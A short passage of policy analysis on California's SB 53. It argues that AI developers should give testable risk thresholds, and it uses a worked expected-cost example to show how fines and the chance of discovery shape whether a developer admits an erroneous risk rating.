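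If careless developers stop claiming to have tested their models properly while careful ones continue, listeners can learn more from the statements that remain. But information is lost if careful developers go quiet too. A legislature can limit this loss by requiring all developers to answer the same questions, so that nobody gains by saying nothing. SB 53 requires every large developer to describe its thresholds, but doesn't require the description to be precise enough to test. California could require developers to give a number, or at least to specify a result that would show they were wrong, and keep the good-faith exception for those who turn out to be wrong.

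Penalties can also discourage a company from admitting its mistakes. Suppose a developer discovers that a risk rating it published was wrong. Admitting this would cost it $5 million in bad publicity. If it keeps quiet and someone finds out, it will lose $20 million in business and pay a $1 million fine. At a 10% chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of $2.1 million, so the developer keeps quiet. Raising the fine to $10 million would increase that cost to only $3 million. If the fine stayed at $1 million but better inspection raised the chance of discovery to 25%, the expected cost of silence would be $5.25 million, and the developer would do better to admit the mistake. But if the state also fined it $1 million for an admitted error, admission would cost $6 million, and the developer would keep quiet again.
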